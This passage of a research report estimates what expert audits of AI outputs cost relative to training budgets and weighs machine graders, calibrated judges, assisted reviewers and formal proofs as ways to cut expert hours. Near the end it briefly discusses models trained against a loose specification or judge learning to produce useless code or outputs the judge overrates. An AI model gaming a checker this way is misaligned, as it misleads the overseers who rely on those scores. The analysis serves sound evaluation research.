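Cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, peak speed is how many a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. They assumed a chip that does 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, utilisation of 15–35% for the main phase of training, and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With those inputs, a run of 10²⁶ operations could cost anywhere from $120 million to $560 million. An audit's share of a training budget is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly five before anyone argues about the audit.

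Denain and Wu also found that the final run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of what developers spend on research computing. Most of the spending goes to experiments, generating synthetic data and models that are never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million.

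The newest large figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion in those six months. If final training runs took 10–23% of that, as at the other three companies, they cost Anthropic roughly $430 million to $1 billion, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

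Spending has kept rising since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

### Audits as a share of the budget

The table compares the three audits with several budgets. The $300 million cost of the run is an assumed round figure within Poleg's range, and the other amounts come from Denain and Wu and from Anthropic's filing.

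| Budget | One audit, $360,000 | Rare-failure audit, $2.7 million | Twenty checkpoints, $7.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, final runs for 2025 models, about $32 million | 1.1% | 8.4% | 23% |
| MiniMax, a year of research computing, $141 million | 0.26% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| One large run, $300 million | 0.12% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI, 2024 final runs, about $500 million | 0.07% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
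| OpenAI, 2024 research computing, $5 billion | 0.007% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic, all computing, first half of 2026, $8.945 billion | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Even the largest of these audits would cost OpenAI or Anthropic less than 1% of what they spend on computing for research or in total. For MiniMax, auditing 20 checkpoints would cost nearly a quarter as much as all of its final runs. A small developer needs as many labels as a large one, so a university group that trains a model for $100,000 would pay more than three times that for a single audit.

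Any frontier developer can afford expert checking at current prices. It would become a bottleneck only if developers needed a large number of audits or the cost of each audit rose steeply.

### The cost of producing the runs

Generating the outputs that experts read can also add to the cost of an audit. It adds nothing if the developer samples outputs already generated during training. But to compare checkpoints on a fixed set of tasks, the developer has to run every checkpoint on those tasks, and agents can use a lot of computing.

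The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across coding, web, science and customer-service tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is about $1.84 a run, or about 0.2% of the cost of a $900 label. At that price, 400 runs cost about $736.

Longer tasks cost much more to run. One attempt by OpenAI's o1 to reproduce a machine-learning paper from PaperBench cost about $400 in model fees plus 12 hours on a GPU rented at $1.50 an hour, or $418 in total. At that rate, 400 runs would cost about $167,000 and raise the price of the audit by 46%, and the 3,000 runs for a rare-failure audit would cost $1.25 million. Evaluating the model on all 20 papers with a machine judge costs about $9,500.

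The price of an audit also depends on the software that wraps the model and gives it tools. In one set of tests, costs on identical tasks differed 33-fold between setups. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. A developer can avoid paying to audit other setups by auditing only the one it sells.

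Measuring reliability raises both costs. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a single attempt may succeed on all eight of eight attempts only 25% of the time, so a developer who cares about consistency has to repeat each task. Running each task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Having experts label all eight attempts at each of 400 tasks would require 3,200 labels and cost $2.9 million.

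The developer could instead get the 400 labels by running 50 tasks eight times each. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less information than attempts at different tasks. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, n labels give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 labels are equivalent to about 89 independent ones, and the worst-case margin of error widens from five points to about 11.

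*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* concludes that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" beside frontier models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Evaluating small models, however, can cost more than training them. The research group EleutherAI released 154 saved versions of each of its 16 small Pythia models, and running a standard set of tests on every version may take more computing than training the models did. The article covers computing costs and machine grading, so expert labels would be an additional cost.

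### What AI companies spend on human data

AI companies already pay for far more expert work than these audits would need, mostly for training data. Mercor's sales to foundation-model companies were running at an annual rate of $1.1 billion in early 2026, and Handshake's AI-training revenue was running at nearly as much in April. Together that is about $2.1 billion a year, and the full total must be well above that because it also includes Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and others.

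The $7.2 million campaign of 20 audits equals 0.3% of the two vendors' combined annual revenue. If their customers moved 1% of that spending to audits, they could buy 58 audits of 400 labels each. The vendors don't publish how much of their revenue comes from judging finished outputs, so some of it may already be paying for audits.

Some researchers argue that the real cost of human work in AI is much higher, because developers don't pay for most of it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 from scratch. Even at low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

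Writing ten trillion words at 1,000 words an hour would take roughly ten billion hours. At $5 an hour, that would cost $50 billion, more than 150 times the cost of a $300 million training run.

One objection to Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is that nobody would pay the full price of replacing the text. People wrote most of it for other reasons, and many developers can train on the same copy, so a fair payment for each use could be much lower. The estimate still shows that computing bills leave out a lot of human labour, but it doesn't show that audits are expensive.

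Training data costs more as a model learns from more of it, but an audit needs the same number of labels however large the training set. If developers had to pay full price for their data, audits would cost even less relative to the total.

The two budgets can overlap, since a developer could recover some of the audit labels' value by training on them afterwards. The next audit would then need new outputs and labels, because a model trained on the old ones will look better than it is.

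### How the share could change

The audit's share of the budget rises if review time grows faster than training costs. If the number of labels, the number of readers and the hourly rate stay the same, the share changes each year by a factor of

g^b / m

where g is the yearly growth in the length of the tasks, m is the yearly growth in the training budget, and b describes how review time grows with length, as in the estimates for long agent runs. Task lengths are growing about 10 times a year if they follow METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose training budgets grow 2.5 times a year. When review time is proportional to length (b = 1), the share rises fourfold a year. When review time grows with the square root of length (b = 0.5), it rises by about 1.3 times (3.16 ÷ 2.5).

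The next table follows the 20-checkpoint campaign, which starts at 2.4% of a $300 million run.

| Year | Hours per reader, b = 1 | Share of the run, b = 1 | Hours per reader, b = 0.5 | Share of the run, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 2.4% | 3 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.6% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 300 | 38% | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 154% | 95 | 4.9% |

In the third year of the proportional case, each expert would need about a year and a half of full-time work to produce one label. No developer would pay for that. Long before then, developers would shrink the sample, check only parts of each output, or stop using expert labels. The rising share is therefore better read as a measure of the pressure to evaluate less thoroughly than as a forecast of spending.

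The 2.5-fold growth in budgets is uncertain. It matches the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but that figure covers all chips and measures computing power rather than dollars. Spending by the two leading developers has grown faster. You puts the growth at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, but both figures include computing for customers and so may overstate the growth in training budgets.

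Task lengths may also grow more slowly than they have recently. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, they would increase by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The table shows the factor by which the audit's share would change each year under each combination. A factor below 1 means that the share falls.

| Growth in the training budget, per year | Tasks 10× longer, b = 1 | Tasks 10× longer, b = 0.5 | Tasks 3.6× longer, b = 1 | Tasks 3.6× longer, b = 0.5 |
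|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (most expensive run since GPT-4) | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2.4× (Epoch AI's 45 frontier models) | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.5× (computing power of chips sold) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3× (OpenAI's computing bill) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4× (Anthropic's computing bill) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The yearly factor depends most on b. If tasks grow tenfold a year, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 divides the factor by 3.2. Slowing task growth from 10 to 3.6 times a year divides it by 2.8 when b is 1, and raising budget growth from 2 to 4 times a year halves it. The evidence for b is also the weakest, because no one has published comparable review times for short and long work.

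The audit share stays constant when g^b equals m. If tasks grow tenfold a year, this requires b = 0.40 when budgets grow 2.5-fold a year and b = 0.60 when they grow fourfold. Experts would therefore have to read long work quite efficiently for audits to keep their current share, even if spending on computing keeps growing at Anthropic's recent pace.

The formula also leaves out any extra readers that longer work may need, which would add to the growth. Budgets can't quadruple every year indefinitely, but the length of the work could keep rising after spending levels off.

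### Are audits too cheap to matter?

There are three reasons, some stronger than others, to think a frontier developer may have a financial incentive to skimp on expert checking, even though the $360,000 audit alone could suggest otherwise.

A developer trains many models, and the final run is a small part of its research computing. Auditing each experiment would still cost little by comparison. Auditing 50 experimental runs once each would cost $18 million, or 0.36% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Most experiments are also small and end early, so few would need a full audit.

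The number of subjects is a bigger problem, because 400 labels spread over the 44 occupations in GDPval would leave about nine per occupation, with a margin of error of around 33 points in each. The audit could miss a proxy that works for accountants but fails for nurses. Auditing each occupation separately would cost $15.8 million for one checkpoint and $317 million for 20, which is more than the $300 million training run but about 6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. A developer could also group similar occupations or give the riskiest ones more labels.

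Delay can cost far more than the experts. Anthropic's computing costs nearly $10 billion a quarter, or about $108 million a day, so a run that used 5% of its capacity would tie up $5.4 million of computing a day. If the run paused for three days at each of 20 checkpoints while experts read, it would idle about $320 million of computing, about 45 times the bill for the labels. Anthropic couldn't easily avoid this expense by giving up the machines, because about 70% of its $630 billion in infrastructure agreements, by value, can't be cancelled, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

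In practice the loss should be much smaller, because a developer can give the waiting machines to other experiments, which already use most of its research computing. If the run continued and the labels then showed that quality had peaked three days earlier, the developer would have wasted about $16 million of computing, more than twice the cost of the labels at all 20 checkpoints. Quicker labels are worth paying extra for whether a team waits or continues. If the machines would otherwise sit idle at $5.4 million a day, paying double for a $360,000 audit would make sense even if it brought the results only two hours sooner.

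People who think expert checking is affordable can reply that a fraction of a percent leaves plenty of room to grow. One percent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending is about $100 million, enough for about 280 audits of 400 labels each. That budget could cover many subjects and checkpoints, and if b is near 0.5 it could absorb a few years of rising review times. If b is near 1 and the cost of a label rises tenfold each year, the same quarterly budget would cover only 28 audits after one year and about three after two, unless it grew.

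The reply is about money, but spending $100 million a quarter also requires enough available experts. At $150 an hour, that budget pays for about 670,000 expert hours, or 51,000 a week. If each expert worked 10 hours a week, this would take about 5,100 experts, or 17% of the people working for Mercor in a typical week at the start of 2026. A vendor could probably find that many in medicine or software. In exploration geophysics, where the earlier example assumed 500 people in the vendor's whole network, the vendor could not spend a budget of that size.

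## Whether machine graders and assisted reviewers can cut the expert hours

Developers who can't find or afford enough expert hours can try to evaluate more work per hour by having experts write criteria that a machine applies, checking a machine grader against a small set of expert labels, giving human reviewers machine help, or replacing some reading with measurements and proofs. Each of these can save time on the tasks where researchers have tried it, but few researchers have checked whether the saving lasts when a stronger model produces the work.

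### Writing the criteria once

Experts can write a rubric once and have a machine grader mark any number of answers against it. HealthBench does this for medical answers, and ResearchRubrics does it for research reports.

The method saves time only if enough outputs share a rubric. If writing a rubric takes W hours, and each of k readers would need h hours to judge one output, the rubric saves time after W / (k × h) outputs. A FrontierCode task takes over 40 hours to prepare, so it would save time after about 40 solutions if a maintainer could judge one in an hour. If two experts would each need four hours to judge a 60-page report, a rubric that took 40 hours to write would save time after five reports on the same question.

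Training doesn't always reach those numbers. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt. If a developer used a coding task only once, one maintainer could read all 16 solutions in 16 hours, less than half the time it takes to prepare the task. Developers therefore gain most from rubrics when they reuse tasks over many training steps and several models.

A general rubric is cheaper than a task-specific one because it covers many tasks. In the RAND study, one six-point scale covered every essay, while each of the 48 biology questions had its own list of up to 22 criteria. Gupta and Chandwani (2026) combined the two approaches in *LH-Bench*, which tests agents on turning designs into web pages and producing teaching videos and presentations. For the teaching material, experts wrote five general criteria, such as technical accuracy, and a language model drafted one to three more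 for each chapter from the experts' notes.

For the web pages, Gupta and Chandwani tested whether expert-written criteria make machine judges more reliable. Three judges scored the same 92 agent runs twice, once with eight criteria written by a language model and once with four written by experienced front-end engineers. The engineers' criteria described events that a judge could find in the log, such as whether the agent had created a file of shared colours and fonts before building the page. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46 with the model's criteria and 0.60 with the engineers'. The two sets also differed in length and style, so the engineers' knowledge may not explain the whole gain.

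The machine judges agreed much less with a human expert. On individual runs, kappa was 0.08 for the finished page and 0.06 for the agent's process, barely better than chance. The judges and the expert did rank the same agent last overall. Only one expert judged the web pages, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's tastes. But the result was similar for the teaching material, which several experts judged. A machine judge matched their choice (a win for either side or a tie) in 52% of 275 comparisons.

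### Calibrating a grader on expert labels

A developer can also keep the rubric simple and use expert labels to decide which machine grader to trust. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of setting up a grader. The simplest gives a model the whole rubric and asks for a score. The other four have a model rewrite the rubric, mark one criterion at a time, split the rubric into weighted parts, or use DSPy software to search for better instructions.

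These methods were tested with five models on four collections that experts had already scored. The table shows the average gap between a grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scoring scale. The baseline is GPT-4.1 nano for the agent logs and an open model built for grading for the other collections.

| Work graded | GPT-4.1, single rubric | Baseline machine | Nonexpert people |
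|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
| Chatbot replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 34.6% | – |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | – | 18.7% |
| Logs of agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 12.9% | – |

The elaborate methods often did worse. With GPT-4.1, DSPy raised the error on harmful requests to 46.9%, perhaps because it tuned its instructions to artificial examples that didn't resemble the real replies. Marking one criterion at a time helped some smaller models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%.

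Grading the 48 biology answers cost about $0.16 by machine and $240 with a research assistant who had taken no more than introductory college biology, a ratio of 1,500. These costs exclude the expert grades used to check both. If three doctoral biologists had each needed the same four hours, at $150 an hour, their grades would have cost $1,800, about 11,000 times the cost of machine grading. A developer who starts without expert grades will therefore spend nearly all the money on calibration.

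The work in these collections was also fairly weak by current standards. School students wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the biology answers. A grader that can spot a small model's mistakes may not spot a leading model's.

### The Remote Labor Index judge

The clearest test of a calibrated grader on newer models comes from the Remote Labor Index, where agents attempt freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. People compare each result with the work a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

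The researchers also built a machine judge to see whether it could replace the people. The judge is an agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept the AI's version. They calibrated it on the work of four older agents (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). People had accepted 3.3% of that work, so they set a single threshold at which the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge on the work of two newer models. The project counts in the table assume 240 projects, a number that fits all the published rates.

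| Models | People accepted | Judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3× |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates: roughly 3 times for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 times for Opus 4.8. If the counts are right, the judge accepted at least 28 GPT-5.5 projects that people had rejected, so at least 65% of its acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of its 45 acceptances (56%) were wrong.

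The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.90 (1 means two rankings match exactly). A developer could use such a judge to tell whether a new model is much better than an old one. But the judge put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than one point apart, while people put them about two points apart. The proxy–gold gap also grew from almost nothing to more than ten points for models only slightly newer than those in the calibration set.

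According to the researchers, this is because judging these projects is itself a demanding computer task. An AI judge has to use professional software competently, which today's agents do badly, so it has the same limits as the agents it judges. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't inspect the file.

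The calibration may also have been weak, because people had accepted only about 32 of the 960 older pieces of work and the judge could match that total without accepting the same 32. The newer agents also ran in a stronger set-up, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Any flaws left in work that has passed an AI critic may be mainly ones that AI judges miss.

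### Judging research proposals

Some judgements that developers would like to automate are matters of taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, four researchers per prompt. For each group of five prompts, a researcher worked alone for 90 minutes and then spent 60 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner. That comes to 90 person-hours (9 groups × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours), or 10 minutes per researcher per proposal, including discussion.

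Most of these labels were too noisy to use. Researchers' initial preferences matched one another 53% of the time, close to chance. Only the judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident after the discussion showed clear agreement, at 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with such a judgement and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. Each remaining pair took about an hour of expert time, or $147 at $150 an hour.

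Fable 5 was the most accurate, at 60%. The other models, including later releases such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Swapping the order of two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt.

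A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent too little time on each proposal, about 10 minutes, and that Fable 5 used too few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time would probably remove some of the human disagreement, since Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal. Longer reading might not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

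Training a judge on an expert's ratings may work better than giving a general model instructions. In *TIGER* (2026), judges trained on the ratings of one of two PhD-level researchers matched that researcher's preferences on 77% or 80% of pairs, depending on the researcher, and the other researcher's on about 75%. Judges trained on language models' ratings matched the researchers on 46–67% of pairs.

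The language models agreed with one another much more. A judge trained on Gemini 3.7's ratings matched Haiku's preferences 91% of the time, and one trained on Haiku's ratings matched Gemini's equally often. Agreement among machine judges is therefore weak evidence that an expert would agree, as the web-page judges in *LH-Bench* also showed.

### Helping the reviewer

A machine can assist a reviewer while a person still makes the final judgment. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with a model that criticised code for human reviewers. Huang and colleagues' audits of research reports are a more recent example.

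The first audit raised accuracy from 60.8% to 80.4% but saved no time per label, because specialists had already spent 17 minutes on each sentence working alone and the audit added as many as 9 more.

More accurate labels can still save hours, because a developer needs fewer of them. Suppose a reader is right with probability a and is equally likely to mislabel a good output and a bad one. When about half the outputs are good, each verdict carries roughly (2a − 1)² as much information about the true pass rate as a perfect verdict. That fraction is 0.047 at the unaided accuracy of 60.8% and 0.37 at the aided accuracy of 80.4%, so the developer would need about eight times as many unaided labels for the same precision. Each aided label takes about one and a half times as long, so aided reviewers would need about a fifth of the hours.

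For that calculation, the developer needs to know how accurate both kinds of reader are, which means planting errors in the work to see how many they catch. The calculation also assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If reviewers accept the agent's errors, extra labels will repeat them.

Skipping the unaided reading would save more time, since a specialist who starts from the agent's evidence might finish in about nine minutes. But people who see a machine's verdict first may defer to it. OpenAI guarded against this in its SWE-Bench Pro audit by having engineers judge first, which loses most of the time saved. A trial could measure this trade-off by planting errors in a set of reports, having matched groups of specialists check them with or without an unaided reading first, and logging their hours.

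### Replacing reading with a measurement or a proof

A measured result can sometimes replace an expert's opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement by having a person or model design a series of experiments on a fixed machine-learning problem, and the score depends on how much computing they need to reach a given result. The organisers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of their average cost per run.

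Models can do well on *TasteVal* and badly on *TASTE* because the tests cover different parts of research. In *TasteVal* the problem is set in advance, while in *TASTE* models judge which proposed project is more worthwhile. An experiment can measure progress on a chosen problem, but researchers may wait years to learn whether the problem was worth choosing.

For software, a formal proof can replace more of the reading. An expert writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Unlike a test suite, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

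The expert then has to review the specification, which is often much shorter than the code. Reviewing a 50-line specification would take 1.7 hours even at 30 lines an hour, compared with 6.7 hours for a 2,000-line change at 300 lines an hour.

Specifications are worth reading slowly because the checker can't detect a requirement that the expert forgot. Suppose an expert requires only that each number in a sorting program's output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the expert also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Reviewers can miss gaps like this, as they did with the flawed SWE-bench tests.

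Such gaps are more dangerous in training, because a model rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof may learn to satisfy a loose specification with useless code. A proof also doesn't show whether people can maintain the program, and nobody can write a complete specification for a persuasive market analysis. In a long report, machine checking is more useful for parts such as calculations and data processing, which leaves the expert more time for the argument.

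### How many labels a machine grader saves

A machine grader approximates expert judgment, so a developer needs fresh expert labels to check it whenever the model changes. Supporters of machine grading can reply that recalibrating the grader takes far fewer labels than having experts grade everything.

They are right about the comparison, but a developer running a spot check was never going to have experts grade everything. The realistic alternative is a random sample, such as the 400-label audit described earlier. A machine grader can shrink that sample if the developer scores a very large number of outputs by machine, has experts label a random few, and uses those labels to correct the machine's average. With the best weighting, the number of labels needed falls from n to

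n × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the machine's verdicts and the experts' verdicts on the new model's outputs. For pass/fail verdicts, if half the outputs pass and the machine errs equally often in both directions, r = 2a − 1, where a is the share of outputs on which the machine and the experts agree.

The table applies the formula to a 400-label audit at $900 a label. The examples come from different kinds of judgement, so they only indicate how high agreement has been in practice.

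| Agreement with experts | Example | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fable 5 on *TASTE* | 384 | $346,000 |
| 66% | OpenAI's grader on GDPval | 359 | $323,000 |
| 83% | PaperBench judge | 226 | $203,000 |
| 90% | – | 144 | $130,000 |
| 95% | – | 76 | $68,000 |

Even with an 83% agreement rate, a machine grader removes less than half of the expert labels. Disagreement among experts also limits the saving, because a machine can't reliably predict verdicts that vary from one expert to the next. Having more experts judge each output makes their combined verdict more predictable but takes more hours per label.

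The formula also shows that the Remote Labor Index judge would have helped little. Even if it had accepted everything that people accepted, its verdicts would have removed at most 31% of the labels for GPT-5.5 and 39% for Opus 4.8.

Experts could have labeled 83 of the GPT-5.5 projects instead of all 240 by checking the 43 that the judge accepted and a random 40 of the 197 it rejected. If they had accepted 15 from the first group and none from the second, the developer could have said with 95% confidence that the true acceptance rate was between about 6% and 12%. That range is wide but well below the judge's 18%, so about a third of the labels would have been enough to show that the judge's rate was too high.

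The saving would probably shrink if a developer trained a model against the judge, because training favours outputs that the judge overrates. The Center for AI Safety used its judge only to measure finished models, and the judge still overrated the newer ones. A developer would need to remeasure r at later checkpoints instead of relying on the value measured at the start.

### Testing whether the saving lasts

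To test whether a grader keeps saving expert labels over time, a developer could calibrate it on today's model and apply it unchanged to the next three releases. For each release, experts would label 400 random outputs without seeing the machine's scores. At $900 a label, the test would cost $1.08 million. If r stayed at 0.9 or above, the developer could, with some confidence, cut later audits to about 76 labels. If r fell from one release to the next, the results would show how quickly the calibration goes out of date.

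The outputs should include long reports and agent runs, since a grader that works on short answers may fail on them. Some should also come from a model that the developer has trained against the grader. The developer would have to record all the expert time, including the hours spent writing rubrics and labelling the calibration set, because this preparation could take more hours than are saved in marking.

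The Center for AI Safety could run a cheaper version with labels it already has, paying only to run the judge. It could recalibrate its judge on every model up to Opus 4.8 and then apply it to Fable 5, for which people have already accepted 15.8% of projects. If the judge's acceptance rate came close to 15.8%, occasional recalibration might be enough to keep it accurate. If the rate was too high again, each new model would probably need its own expert labels.
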